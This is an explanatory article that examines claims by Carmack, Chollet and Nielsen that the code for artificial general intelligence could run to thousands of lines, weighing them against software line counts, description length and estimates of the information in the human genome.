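# Estimates that artificial general intelligence needs only thousands of lines of code

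## What does it mean to call a general intelligence a short program?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can learn and do most of the intellectual work that people can, though people who make predictions about it disagree on what test it would have to pass. John Carmack, the programmer who co-founded the game studio id Software, predicted on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* in 2022 that the code for AGI would probably run to tens of thousands of lines, not millions. He contrasted this with a web browser or an operating system, either of which is too long for one person to write. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs puzzle benchmarks, gave a lower estimate of under 10,000 lines in 2026.

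A line of code is one line of the instructions a programmer writes for a computer. To judge a claim about how many lines AGI needs, a reader has to know which code the speaker is counting and how much a line of it can contain.

### Three meanings of "the code"

To build a modern AI system, programmers write a program that adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the system does well on examples. Most of the system's information is in these weights rather than in code the programmers wrote. The weights belong to a neural network, a series of layers of simple arithmetic that turns an input (an image, say) into an output (the name of what is in it).

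"The code for AGI" could mean the learning code, which is the human-written source of the program that learns, excluding the libraries it calls and anything it has learned. It could also mean the trained system, which is the learning code plus the weights. Or it could mean everything a computer needs to run the trained system, which adds the software stack of libraries, compilers, drivers and operating system.

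A program that reads handwritten digits shows how far apart these are. Suppose each image is 28 pixels by 28, so that the input is 784 brightness values, and the output is ten scores, one for each digit. A programmer would probably write this in the language Python with PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. As IBM's *What is PyTorch?* explains, the single call `torch.nn.Linear(n, m)` creates a layer with n inputs and m outputs. Such a layer holds one weight for every pairing of an input with an output, plus one more for each output. Three calls make a serviceable network:

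- 784 inputs to 512 outputs: 784 × 512 + 512 = 401,920 weights
- 512 inputs to 512 outputs: 512 × 512 + 512 = 262,656 weights
- 512 inputs to 10 outputs: 512 × 10 + 10 = 5,130 weights

The network has 669,706 weights in total. The rest of the program loads the images, measures the error in the network's answers, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats. The whole program is about 40 lines, or some 1,600 characters, so it learns roughly 400 weights per character of code. At the usual four bytes each, the weights take up 2.7 MB, nearly 1,700 times the space of the code. Changing each 512 in the code to 1,024 adds only four characters but raises the number of weights to 1,863,690.

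This digit reader's learning code is 40 lines long, but the trained system is much bigger because it includes the weights. Without them, it cannot tell a 3 from an 8 until somebody trains it again. The software stack is bigger still. Factory, a company that sells AI coding tools, puts PyTorch at about 570,000 lines of Python, 800,000 of C++, 390,000 of C++ headers and 110,000 of CUDA, the language for programming Nvidia's graphics chips. The total is almost 1.9 million lines, excluding the outside code that PyTorch bundles. An automated count, *pytorch / pytorch*, lists 1.19 million lines of main code and 477,000 of tests.

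Older software divides in a similar way. In notes released with the source code of its 1993 shooting game *Doom*, id Software warned that "you still need real DOOM data", meaning the levels, pictures and sounds, and that the code compiles and runs only on Linux. So the game also consists of a program, content and a stack underneath. But artists and designers had to make *Doom*'s levels by hand because running the engine doesn't produce them, whereas learning code produces its own weights when given data and computing time. This makes a short program for AGI a more interesting idea than a short game engine that depends on other people to build its levels.

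Carmack's estimate refers to the learning code. In a 2023 interview, Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, he granted that today's AI programs sit on "a big framework of supporting ecosystem stuff" but said that "the core logic is not a big program". His estimate is therefore compatible with an enormous trained system and a supporting software stack of many millions of lines.

### Why lines are a poor unit

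The number of lines is a loose measure of a program's size. Sanglard (2012), in *Doom3 Source Code Review*, lists the sizes of id Software's game engines and remarks in passing that line count is "not usually a good metric for anything", although it gives some idea of the effort needed to understand a program. The counting tool Sanglard used reports 601,047 lines of code for *Doom 3*, excluding 137,974 blank lines and 164,934 lines of comments, which are notes that the computer ignores. With those included, the total is about 904,000 lines.

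Line counts also vary with the tool used. Sanglard gives 39,079 lines for the engine of the original *Doom*, while GitGalaxy's *The Architecture of DOOM*, a page by the makers of a code scanner, gives 29,164 for the released source, a quarter fewer. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* (2026), the blogger sk ran four counters on the same files from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and got totals between 40.4 and 43.2 million. One counter missed about two million lines because it did not recognise a type of file that describes hardware.

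Differences of a quarter hardly matter to a claim about thousands of lines against millions, but style and libraries can change the count by much more. Wang (2026) looked at nanochat, a deliberately compact program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a small chatbot. Its code for training with eight-bit numbers, which saves time and memory, takes about 150 lines, while torchao, a library offering the same technique, uses about 2,000, or thirteen times as many. The choice of language also affects the count, since one line of Python can multiply two large tables of numbers, while a language closer to the machine needs three nested loops. And a programmer who moves 5,000 lines out of a program and into a library shortens the program by nearly 5,000 lines without changing what the computer does.

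### Description length

Computer scientists have a more consistent measure than lines of code, called description length, which is the number of bits needed to specify something exactly. A bit is a choice between 0 and 1, and eight bits make a byte. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, in some fixed programming language.

The first million digits of pi look patternless, but a program of a few lines can print them all, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. A million digits from rolls of a ten-sided die look much the same, but almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings that could serve as programs, and each program outputs at most one string. Because short programs are so scarce, fewer than one string in 500 has a description that saves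 ten bits or more. Saying that something complicated has a short program is therefore a strong claim, since only a small minority of complicated-looking things do.

The definition mentions a fixed language, which seems to bring back the trouble with lines. A theorem limits the damage. Take two general-purpose languages, A and B, and let K_A(x) and K_B(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs for an object x in each. Then

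K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where c is the length of an interpreter for B written in A, that is, a program in A that can run any program in B. The proof is one step long. Put the interpreter in front of the shortest B program for x, and the two together are a program in A that outputs x. The constant c is the same for every x, however large, and the same argument works with A and B exchanged.

The constant is negligible for very large objects, but it might be most of the total for a program of 10,000 lines. Somebody could invent a language in which a complete AGI is a one-word program, with all the real content in the interpreter. PyTorch is a mild case of this. Learning code that calls it is short partly because the library already defines what a layer is and how to work out which way to adjust each weight. Much of PyTorch supports particular chips or provides functions that a given program never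 calls, so its 1.9 million lines greatly overstate how much of it the digit reader uses. Still, a fair count of learning code depends on whether the library supplies only fast arithmetic or some of the ideas as well.

In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen doubts that anyone will find a truly tiny intelligent program in "Python (or C or Lisp, or whatever)". He leaves the choice of language open, which is reasonable for ordinary languages because none of them has intelligence built in.

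The 40-line program that produced the digit reader's weights also needed the training images, so its length alone doesn't show that the weights have low Kolmogorov complexity. If there were 60,000 images at 784 bytes each, they would take up 47 MB uncompressed, far more than the 2.7 MB of weights. The code alone specifies a learner, and what it learns depends on the data.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object. A working program sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest one, but there is no general method for proving that nothing shorter exists. A 10,000-line AGI would therefore show that 10,000 lines are enough (given its libraries), but decades of failure to write one would not show that more are needed. Any program that passes the test for AGI counts, rather than one particular string, so the relevant length is that of the shortest program that passes. An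 easier test can reduce that length but not increase it. Length also does not determine running time, so a short program may take longer than the age of the universe to finish.

### From lines to bytes

Comparing a line count with, for example, the information in a genome requires converting lines to characters, and 40 characters a line is a good average. Karpathy's notes to *nanochat* give about 330 KB of text for about 8,000 lines, or 41 characters a line. The Linux files that sk measured hold 1.596 billion bytes in 42.6 million lines, or 37 a line. Both averages include blank lines and comments.

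At 40 characters a line and one byte a character, 10,000 lines of code take up 400 KB. Source code is very repetitive. Assuming, as a round figure, that a compression program shrinks it to a quarter of its size, 100 KB remain, or 800,000 bits, which is two bits a character. Nielsen puts the information content of English text at about one bit a letter, so a better compressor might halve the figure again, while terse code would shrink less. The 100 KB estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is tolerable when the quantities being compared differ by factors of a thousand.

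The table applies this rate to some familiar software. The browser figures are for Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, and come from Open Hub, which tracks open-source projects.

| Program | Lines of code, without blanks and comments | Size at 40 characters a line | Compressed to a quarter | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader, learning code | 40 | 1.6 KB | 0.4 KB | worked example |
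| A program of 10,000 lines | 10,000 | 400 KB | 100 KB | worked example |
| *Doom*, engine | 39,079 | 1.6 MB | 0.4 MB | Sanglard |
| *Doom 3* | 601,047 | 24 MB | 6 MB | Sanglard |
| Linux kernel 7.2 (test release) | about 32.4 million | 1.3 GB | 320 MB | sk |
| Firefox | 32.7 million | 1.3 GB | 330 MB | Open Hub |
| Chromium | 37.0 million | 1.5 GB | 370 MB | Open Hub |

At the tens of thousands of lines Carmack estimates, the core of an AGI would be about as long as the engine of *Doom*, which a handful of people wrote in the early 1990s. A browser is roughly a thousand times longer. Carmack put Chrome at 20 to 30 million lines in the Dallas Innovates interview. Open Hub's count is higher, but only 18.9 million of Chromium's lines are in C++, its main language, and much of the rest is HTML, XML and other supporting material.

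The comparison with a browser somewhat understates AGI's relative length. Google's *Chrome and Chromium* notes that Chrome's credits page lists over 500 technologies and projects the browser uses. A count of the browser's source may include many of them, while a count of learning code excludes its libraries by definition. If the digit reader had to include PyTorch and the Linux kernel, it would have about 34 million lines, more than Firefox. No AGI that runs on an ordinary computer could be short by that standard, so the comparison is useful only for the new code that programmers would have to write.

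According to sk, most of the Linux kernel's growth comes from drivers, the code that operates particular devices, and very little comes from the core code that allocates memory and processor time. The driver for AMD's graphics chips alone has about 6.35 million lines, many of them in machine-generated tables. An operating system is long because it needs code for each of a great many devices. Carmack expects the code for a general intelligence to contain a few general mechanisms, and the system to learn the particulars. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, held nearly the opposite view. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Minsky wrote that the power of intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". If Minsky was right, and if programmers have to write each of those many mechanisms by hand, the source code of an AGI would look much more like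 the Linux kernel than like *Doom*.

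## Who has given a number, and what did each of them count?

Carmack and Chollet have each estimated how many lines of code AGI would need, and Nielsen has named a length that he thinks would be too short. Their numbers aren't directly comparable because the three men differ on what the program must be able to do and how much it can get from elsewhere. A single program might satisfy one of them but not the others.

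### How firmly each of them put it

Carmack brought up the length of the program on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2022, while explaining why he had chosen to work on AGI. He had also considered working on cheap nuclear fission, but that would have involved politics and a sizeable team. He said AGI might give one individual more leverage than at any other moment in history, partly because one person could conceivably write the code.

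He hedged the estimate when he first gave it, saying that "nobody can say absolutely on any of these things" but that he was "not a madman for saying that it is likely" that the code will come to tens of thousands of lines. Later in the conversation he repeated the figure without the "likely". In February 2023 he told Dallas Innovates that the code would be "a few tens of thousands" of lines, presumably 20,000 to 50,000, and that he could "really back up" his belief that one person could write that much. He conceded that "the smart money" was on a team of researchers.

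Carmack also gave percentages for when AGI might appear. In 2022 he put the chance of seeing "signs of life" of AGI by about 2030 at 55 to 60%, up from 50% a couple of years before. In 2023 he gave 60% for 2030 and 95% for 2050. These forecasts are separate from his estimate of code length, so an AGI of ten million lines in 2029 would support them but contradict that estimate.

Chollet's estimate is harder to quote exactly. He gave it in March 2026 on the Y Combinator Startup Podcast, whose notes for the episode list a chapter called "Could AGI Fit in 10,000 Lines of Code?" According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-written summary of the episode, he thinks the code of a true AGI might take fewer than 10,000 lines and draw on a separate store of knowledge. The summary may not use Chollet's exact words, and it misspells the name of his company, Ndea, as "NDIA". The figure of 10,000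 is fairly safe because it also appears in the chapter title. The "might" is less certain, although the question mark in the title also suggests that he was raising a possibility, which would be weaker than Carmack's "likely".

According to Summify, Chollet also predicts that AGI could arrive as early as 2030 and gives his own company's approach only a 10 to 15% chance of success. If so, he must think it quite possible that somebody else will reach AGI first by another method. His figure of 10,000 lines would then be an estimate of how short an AGI's code can be, and the first AGI anyone builds could be longer.

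Nielsen gives a lower limit. In Neural Networks and Deep Learning (2015), he writes that he doesn't believe anyone will ever find a program of "anywhere up to a thousand lines of code" that implements artificial intelligence. Shortly before, he admits to a "prejudice" in favour of a simple algorithm for intelligence. The two statements are compatible if a simple algorithm can take more than a thousand lines, and he hopes that researchers will one day understand enough to write "a longer program". An AGI of 9,000 lines would confirm Chollet's estimate without contradicting Nielsen.

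Nielsen recommends that researchers act as though an extremely simple algorithm exists, even though he doubts that one does. He argues that an optimist has the courage to try new things and may learn enough from them to build something more complicated that works. He also thinks that when the evidence about a big idea is weak, researchers can do better by developing the idea than by trying to settle whether it is true. This may be good advice if the failed attempts teach people something, but it is not a reason to think that the short program exists.

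Carmack reasoned in a similar way about his own prospects. He told Dallas Innovates that a couple of percent chance of achieving something worth trillions of dollars is "not a bad bet". On those terms he was right, since two percent of one trillion dollars is $20 billion, a thousand times the $20 million that investors had put into his company, Keen Technologies. But he openly said that the bet would probably fail, and a person can sensibly take such a bet while believing only that the program could be short.

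### What comes from outside the program

Carmack expects the missing ideas to work "in concert with GPUs at scale" and with data that everybody can already access. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in neural networks. In 2022 he guessed that a human-level AGI would need thousands of GPUs and might cost $1,000 an hour to run at first, falling to $1 an hour after a couple of decades of better hardware.

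He also said on the podcast that the entire code "will easily fit on a thumb drive". At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines take up 2 MB. A 64 GB drive could hold that along with the source code of PyTorch and the Linux kernel, which total less than 1.5 GB. It could not hold the trained weights of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Carmack put their number at about 160 billion, which would take up 320 GB at two bytes each.

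So the spy would steal a program that had not yet learned anything. Carmack himself said that a thief would still have to build the right data centre and provide a suitable "life experience curriculum" before the program became valuable. For the same reason, he does not expect an AGI to escape and take over the world's computers overnight. Fridman asked whether it could spread across billions of phones instead of using a data centre. Carmack answered that a million phones might do the work of a thousand GPUs, but the slow connections between them could cut the speed to a thousandth.

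Carmack imagines teaching the system much as one would a child. It might watch *Sesame Street* and play old console games, perhaps on screens in a virtual room, while a specialist in child development talks to it and tells it when it has been good or bad. He sees no need for a robot body, since a simulated world can provide much of what a physical one would. But a simulated world is also software, and the engine of *Doom* alone is about as long as the whole AGI he predicts. His figure makes sense only if the virtual room and the games count as teaching materials rather than as part of the program.

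Chollet's 10,000 lines operate on a large knowledge base, and an earlier plan of his may show how the two fit together. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* describes a system with a growing library of abstractions, which are reusable building blocks for programs. A neural network first extracts these from massive datasets. For each new problem, the network identifies promising blocks, and a search procedure assembles them into a program. This is a kind of program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits given examples.

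Suppose a puzzle shows three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the second grid contains only the largest shape from the first, mirrored and recoloured red. The library already has functions that find the shapes in a grid, pick the largest, mirror a shape and recolour it. The system has to discover that these four functions, in this order, turn the first grid of every pair into the second.

A library of 1,000 functions allows 1,000⁴, or a trillion, sequences of four. If the network can narrow the choice to ten likely functions at each step, only 10,000 sequences remain, and a computer can try them all in moments. If "mirror the largest shape" proves useful in other puzzles, the system can save it as a new function, so that finding the shapes, picking the largest and mirroring it takes one step instead of three.

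If the knowledge base in Chollet's 2026 estimate is something like this library, his 10,000 lines cover the code that suggests, assembles, tests and saves functions. The library itself could be far longer. A million saved functions of ten lines each would be ten million lines, nearly a third of the length of Firefox. Chollet could fairly leave them out because nobody would have typed them, as Carmack leaves out a neural network's weights. But weights are numbers, which nobody would count in lines, while some of what Chollet's system learns is itself code, so "under 10,000 lines" is true only of the part that people write.

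Nielsen is less explicit about what the program gets from outside its own code. He writes of a program that "implements artificial intelligence" and does not separate the learning code from what it learns. He does observe that human genes lead to an intelligent adult only if the child has good nutrition and a stimulating environment, so presumably he would also allow a program to learn from its environment.

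### What the program has to be able to do

In 2022, Carmack said he expected the first AGI to know very little. It would be the equivalent of a toddler with learning disabilities, able to engage with a favourite TV show or video game and learn in a recognisably human way. He thinks the rest would then be "a done deal", because its teachers, unlike a child's, could return it to an earlier state after a bad lesson, or teach several copies by different methods and keep the method that worked best. Eventually it would become a universal remote worker, able to do anything that people do through a computer.

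His account of the milestone varies. In 2023 he defined signs of life as a being that most people would recognise as intelligent, conscious and "sort of on the same level" as humans. Later in the same interview he returned to a lower standard, a toddler that "can't even do multiplication".

The line count would be higher if turning a toddler-level program into a remote worker took new code as well as lessons. Carmack seems to think that lessons would be enough, but he also wants to put an "army of engineers" on the job, who would presumably write more code. His estimate is easiest to defend as the length of the program that first learns like a toddler, excluding any code added later.

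Chollet defines AGI as a system that can learn any new task with about as little practice as a person needs. His ARC-AGI benchmarks test this with unfamiliar puzzles and, in the third version, with small video games that come without instructions. The system has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it. Its score depends on how efficiently it uses actions compared with people, who typically master such a game within hundreds to thousands of actions, according to Summify.

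This definition makes a low number easier to believe. Someone who has never studied Portuguese is no less intelligent for being unable to speak it, and by Chollet's standard their intelligence depends on how quickly they would learn it. Portuguese belongs in the knowledge base, along with chemistry, law and everything else that people can study, and programmers have to write only the procedure for learning. Summify likens this procedure to the scientific method, which takes only a few pages to explain even though its results fill libraries.

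However, how quickly anyone learns depends on what they already know. A person who picks up a new video game in a few hundred actions already knows that keys open doors and that falling into a pit is usually bad. A 10,000-line program with an empty knowledge base would probably need much more practice, and so would fail Chollet's test until it had filled the base. The estimate therefore holds only if the program can fill the base from data by itself. If programmers had to write the entries by hand, the count would have to include them.

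Nielsen sets a higher standard than a toddler's abilities, calling a computer intelligent only if its abilities match or exceed human thinking. He defines a simple algorithm for intelligence as one that can think "along essentially the same lines as the human brain", though he accepts that other forms of intelligence may exist. A short program that worked nothing like a brain might therefore fall outside his question, but it would suit Chollet, who wants to find the basic principles of intelligence without copying biology.

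### How many ideas are missing

Carmack bets that AGI needs fewer than six further insights, and that each "can probably be written on the back of an envelope". He admits that nobody knows what they are.

If the back of an envelope holds 20 lines of code, six insights come to 120 lines, which is less than 1% of a 20,000-line program. Nearly all of the program would then consist of existing ideas and ordinary engineering, such as loading data, dividing the work among thousands of GPUs and saving the results. Carmack said that GPT-3, Imagen (Google's image generator) and AlphaFold (DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins) each had thousands of lines of source code, excluding the underlying frameworks. His figure for AGI is about ten times that, which leaves ample room for a few insights and their supporting code.

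He hinted at what was missing. The models of 2022 took an input and produced an output, whereas he wanted "a being" that keeps learning throughout its life and has a long-term memory. He thought one of the missing insights might concern reward, the signal that measures how well a learning system is doing. His example was Gato, a DeepMind model that could play many Atari games and do other tasks. Gato had learned the games from other programs, each of which relied on a reward rule that somebody had written by hand for that game. A system with something like curiosity might need only one rule for all the games.

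For the same reason, Carmack expects a general system to need less code than a collection of specialized ones. In 2023 he said that thousands of programmers were adding abilities to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and he called the work of combining these abilities "throw-away programming". Such code grows with every new task. A system that could learn the tasks would not need it, although this does not show how long that system's own code would be.

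Carmack's confidence that so few ideas are missing comes largely from how he learned the field. Around 2019 he spent a week programming its fundamentals himself. He later asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, for a reading list, and got about 40 papers that Sutskever said would teach him 90% of what mattered. After working through them, Carmack concluded that the previous decade's progress depended on a handful of relatively simple ideas, and he expects the remaining ones to be similar. He also argues from the small size of the human genome, as does the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose own estimate is about a million lines.

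The reading list is decent evidence about the ideas researchers had already found, but much weaker evidence about the rest. People tend to find simple ideas first, so the missing ones may well be harder, and insights that nobody has had are difficult to count. Carmack answers that some of them may already be in print. He thinks researchers dropped promising ideas in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s because their computers were too slow, and that somebody might now combine an old paper with a result from animal training and another from neuroscience. Such ideas would be easier to find than new ones, but we still wouldn't know whether there are five or fifty of them.

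Nielsen agrees with Carmack that the ideas will be simple and powerful, but he expects there to be many of them and thinks the field has a long way to go. He ends his appendix with a story about the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who listened to enthusiasts and sceptics of AI shouting at each other in the 1980s and then remarked that some of the developments in question might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Nielsen calls this a perfect response.

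Needing a hundred insights instead of six would add little to the length of the program. At 100 lines each, a hundred insights make 10,000 lines, which is at the edge of Chollet's limit and well within Carmack's. So Carmack could be right about the program's length and wrong by decades about when somebody will write it. The number of missing insights is a better guide to how close AGI is than the number of lines, but estimates of it rest on much weaker evidence.

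Nielsen's own argument for a simple algorithm rests mostly on the history of science. He writes that in the 16th century only a foolish optimist would have expected a few principles to explain the motions of the stars, planets and comets, but Newton later explained them all, and the tides, with one theory of gravitation. Nielsen also cites the periodic table and natural selection. He uses the same argument against Minsky, suggesting that the brain's different regions might arise from common principles, much as comets and planets move differently under the same force.

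These examples are a good reason not to conclude that intelligence is complicated just because it looks complicated. But they are all successes, so they don't show how often the search for a simple explanation fails. Natural selection is also an awkward example because a biologist can state the principle in a sentence and still have no idea how to build an eye. Evolution took roughly three billion years to produce the first true eyes. If intelligence is like that, a very short program for it might exist but take too long to run to be useful.

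Chollet relies on the minimum description length principle, which holds that the shortest model of some data is the one most likely to apply to new data. Newton's law, for instance, is much shorter than a table of the planets' past positions, and unlike the table it predicts where they will be next year. Ndea wants its system to find short models like this, made of symbols rather than millions of weights. But the principle applies to the models the system finds, and a long, complicated program could be very good at finding short ones, so the principle gives little support to the figure of 10,000 lines. To support that figure, Chollet must also assume that intelligence comes down to a few basic principles, which is close to what Nielsen calls his prejudice.

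Carmack and Chollet also have a stake in the answer. Both founded companies to look for ideas outside the mainstream of AI research, and such companies have better prospects if a few good ideas can do what others are trying to do with billions of dollars of hardware. This is not a reason to dismiss their estimates, since people often start companies because of what they already believe.

| Speaker | Lines of code | What the lines cover | What comes from outside | What the program must do | How firmly he put it |
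|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmack (Lex Fridman Podcast, 2022; Dallas Innovates, 2023) | Tens of thousands | The learning code | Libraries, thousands of GPUs, existing data, a curriculum and teachers | Learn like a toddler, and after enough teaching do any job that people do through a computer | "Likely" in 2022, more firmly in 2023 |
| Chollet (Summify, 2026) | Under 10,000 | The code that learns and searches | A large knowledge base | Learn any new task as efficiently as a person | Apparently as a possibility |
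| Nielsen (Neural Networks and Deep Learning, 2015) | More than 1,000 | A program for AI, with no stated boundary between code and learned content | Presumably an upbringing, as for a child | Match or exceed human thinking | As a personal belief, on evidence he calls inconclusive |

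## Does the brain show that the program can be short?

Carmack and Kurzweil both argue from human DNA. A person grows from a single cell, whose DNA holds less information than many video games. If that is enough to build a brain that can learn almost anything, a program of similar size might be enough for a machine. In the Dallas Innovates interview, Carmack called this "our existence proof of humanity". Estimating the number of lines from this argument takes several more steps, some of which are close to guesses.

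### What the genome can hold

The human genome, a full set of human DNA, has about 3.1 billion chemical units called base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to specify, so the genome can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 MB. That is about twice the size of Chromium's compressed source code.

The human genome also holds far too little information to list the brain's connections. The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, could list every connection between the worm's neurons, as Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, points out in lecture slides on what the genome encodes. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 of these connections, called synapses. Naming the two neurons that each synapse joins takes about 16.5 bits, so the full list would take about 115,000 bits, or 14 KB. The worm's genome holds at least 100 million bits, so the list would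 use only about a thousandth of its capacity.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion connections. Identifying one connection by the two neurons it joins takes 73 bits, so listing every connection would take 7.3 quadrillion bits, more than a million times what the genome can hold.

So human DNA must contain rules that produce connections. If genes sorted neurons into 100 types and set one connection probability for each pair of sending and receiving types, they would need to specify 10,000 probabilities, no matter how many neurons there were. A million neurons have a trillion possible connections, so each probability would govern 100 million of them. The network would have about the right share of connections between each pair of types, but which individual neurons connected would be random. Nielsen concludes in Neural Networks and Deep Learning that the genome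 can specify only "the broad architecture and basic principles" of the brain.

However, these principles don't have to be principles of learning. A genome could also use its capacity for thousands of separate wiring rules, each for a particular instinct. The size of the genome limits how much information it can hold, but we need other evidence to know what that information is for.

### From megabytes to lines

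Much of the genome probably does very little. Comparisons between mammals suggest that natural selection has preserved roughly a tenth of human DNA, while mutations elsewhere have mostly made no difference. A tenth of the genome is 78 MB, and this has to cover the whole body. The brain's share can't be calculated precisely because many genes do the same job in several organs. For example, the brain and the liver both need genes for enzymes that release energy from sugar.

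Kurzweil reached a similar size by compressing the genome. Kurzweil (2007) said that lossless compression, which discards no information, could shrink the genome to between 50 and 100 million bytes if the method also used what biologists know about the genome's structure. He gave the example of a sequence called Alu, which he said occurs 300,000 times. Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, reported the rest of the calculation from a talk Kurzweil gave in 2010. Kurzweil took the lower figure of 50 million bytes, assigned about half to the brain, and equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code. Terry Sejnowski, who headed the computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain.

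It is doubtful that the genome compresses to Kurzweil's 50 MB. An Alu sequence is about 300 letters long, so 300,000 copies contain 90 million letters, or 3% of the genome. Biologists now count more than a million copies, which make up about a tenth. Repeated sequences of every kind account for roughly half the genome, so even if they all compressed to nothing, about 390 MB would remain. In practice more would remain, because the copies have mutated separately for millions of years and lossless compression has to record each difference. To reach 50 MB, Kurzweil would have to discard a lot of DNA as unimportant, but he said in 2007 that his total included the so-called junk DNA, since it affects how genes work.

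Kurzweil's figure has also changed over time. His 2001 Edge essay, *One Half an Argument*, puts the useful information in the genome at 23 million bytes. *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (Kurzweil, 2002) puts it at 12 million. Five years later, he said 50 to 100 million. These numbers differ by up to a factor of eight, which suggests that none of them was measured very carefully. Still, 50 MB is not far from the 78 MB that natural selection seems to have preserved, so the later figure may be roughly right for a different reason.

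Nielsen starts instead from the difference between human and chimpanzee DNA, which is about 125 million base pairs, or 4% of the total. At two bits each, this comes to 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of the difference concerns the brain, so Nielsen assumes half for the sake of argument and gets 125 million bits, or 15.6 MB. He compares this with 25 million words of English, about 30 times the length of the King James Bible. He thinks one person might never understand that much, but a group of specialists could.

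Nielsen's number, 125 million bits (15.6 MB), measures the difference between a chimpanzee's brain and a human one, and that difference can take much less information to describe than either brain. A software patch, which contains only the altered lines of a program, might be 100 lines long when the program is a million, and it is useless without the program. Similarly, 15.6 MB might turn a chimpanzee's brain into a human one, but a programmer doesn't have a chimpanzee's brain to start from. Nielsen concedes that the key to intelligence may lie mostly in what the two species share. He guesses that the most interesting principles are in the 125 million bits, but admits that this is a kind of human chauvinism.

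The figure could also be too high. Harmless mutations build up in every species, so most of the 125 million differences probably have no effect on the brain or anything else.

Carmack told Dallas Innovates that a person's entire DNA is less than a gigabyte and that the brain is a "tiny slice of it", about 40 megabytes, "and it's not tightly coded". This slice is about 5% of the genome, while Kurzweil and Nielsen each assign half of their totals to the brain. The three results are close partly by luck, because Carmack starts with a larger total than the other two but assigns a smaller share of it to the brain.

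The table converts these sizes into lines of code at 10 bytes a line, the rate for source code compressed to a quarter of its size. Kurzweil used 25 bytes a line, but he had already compressed the genome, so the code should be compressed too.

| Estimate | What it covers | Size | Equivalent lines of code | Multiple of 50,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | The body, with no compression | 775 MB | 78 million | 1,550 |
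| Preserved tenth of the genome | The body | 78 MB | 7.8 million | 155 |
| Carmack (Dallas Innovates) | The brain | 40 MB | 4 million | 80 |
| Kurzweil (Ganapati) | The brain | 25 MB | 2.5 million | 50 |
| Nielsen (Neural Networks and Deep Learning) | The difference between human and chimpanzee brains | 15.6 MB | 1.6 million | 31 |

All three estimates for the brain are in the millions of lines. Carmack's figure of 40 MB is 80 to 200 times too big for a program of 20,000 to 50,000 lines. He remarks that DNA is not tightly coded, which accounts for some of the difference. But if 40 MB of DNA could be compressed to a quarter of its size, as source code can, it would still equal a million lines, 20 to 50 times too many.

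The genome argument is therefore a good reply to the view that a brain-like program must be astronomically long. Kurzweil says he meant it to answer the notion that such a program would take "trillions of lines of code". Four million lines is about an eighth of the Linux kernel. Reaching Carmack's figure also requires assuming that the learning algorithm is only about 1% of the brain's specification. For Chollet's 10,000 lines, the algorithm would have to be about a quarter of 1% of Carmack's 40 MB.

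### The cell that reads the DNA

The biologist Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, rejects the whole calculation. He describes the genome as a seed that starts a process, and says that later activities and interactions add progressively more information to it. On this view, the size of the genome puts no upper limit on the complexity of the brain.

Description length makes the disagreement more precise, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. DNA is like a program in a language that only a living cell can run. To run the brain's DNA, a computer would need an interpreter that did everything the cell and the womb do. Nobody has written one, and it might be much longer than the brain's share of the genome.

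Kurzweil compares the genome to the formula for the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed shape produced by repeatedly squaring a number and adding a constant. A picture of the set can take up billions of bytes, while the formula is, by his count, six letters long. The comparison shows that a short rule can have a very complicated result. But the formula uses only multiplication and addition, which every programming language already includes, while a program that grew a brain from the genome would also need code for how an embryo develops.

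The usual reply to Myers is that every organ uses the same cellular machinery. Liver cells copy DNA and build proteins much as neurons do, but a liver cannot think, so whatever makes the brain intelligent should be in the instructions specific to the brain. The genome also encodes nearly all of this machinery, so the full 775 MB already includes most of it. Zador cites Dolly the sheep as evidence that the genome encodes almost everything an individual inherits. Scientists made Dolly by putting DNA from one ewe's cell into another ewe's egg, and she took after the ewe that supplied the DNA. But the egg also came from a sheep, so the result shows where the differences between sheep come from and is much weaker evidence about how much information all sheep's eggs have in common.

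The reply also doesn't help a programmer, who can't use a cell as a software library. In principle, a computer could simulate the chemistry of a growing embryo from the laws of physics, which are short, but the simulation would take far too long to be practical. A practical program would have to skip the embryo and do directly what the finished brain does when it learns. This could take more or fewer lines than the DNA suggests. So the genome is a rough guide to the length of a usable program, and Myers is right that it doesn't set a strict limit.

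Some of the information that development adds would not lengthen the program. Myers notes that pyramidal neurons, a very common type in the cortex, share a basic form but are each "as unique as a snowflake", and that the genome doesn't specify the differences. He says a brain with identical neurons wouldn't work. If the differences are due to chance, a program can make equally good ones with a random number generator. PyTorch does this for the digit reader, filling each new layer with random weights without extra code. If the differences come from experience, they are learned content, which Carmack's estimate excludes. They would lengthen the program only if they came from the chemistry of growth and the brain's intelligence depended on their exact pattern.

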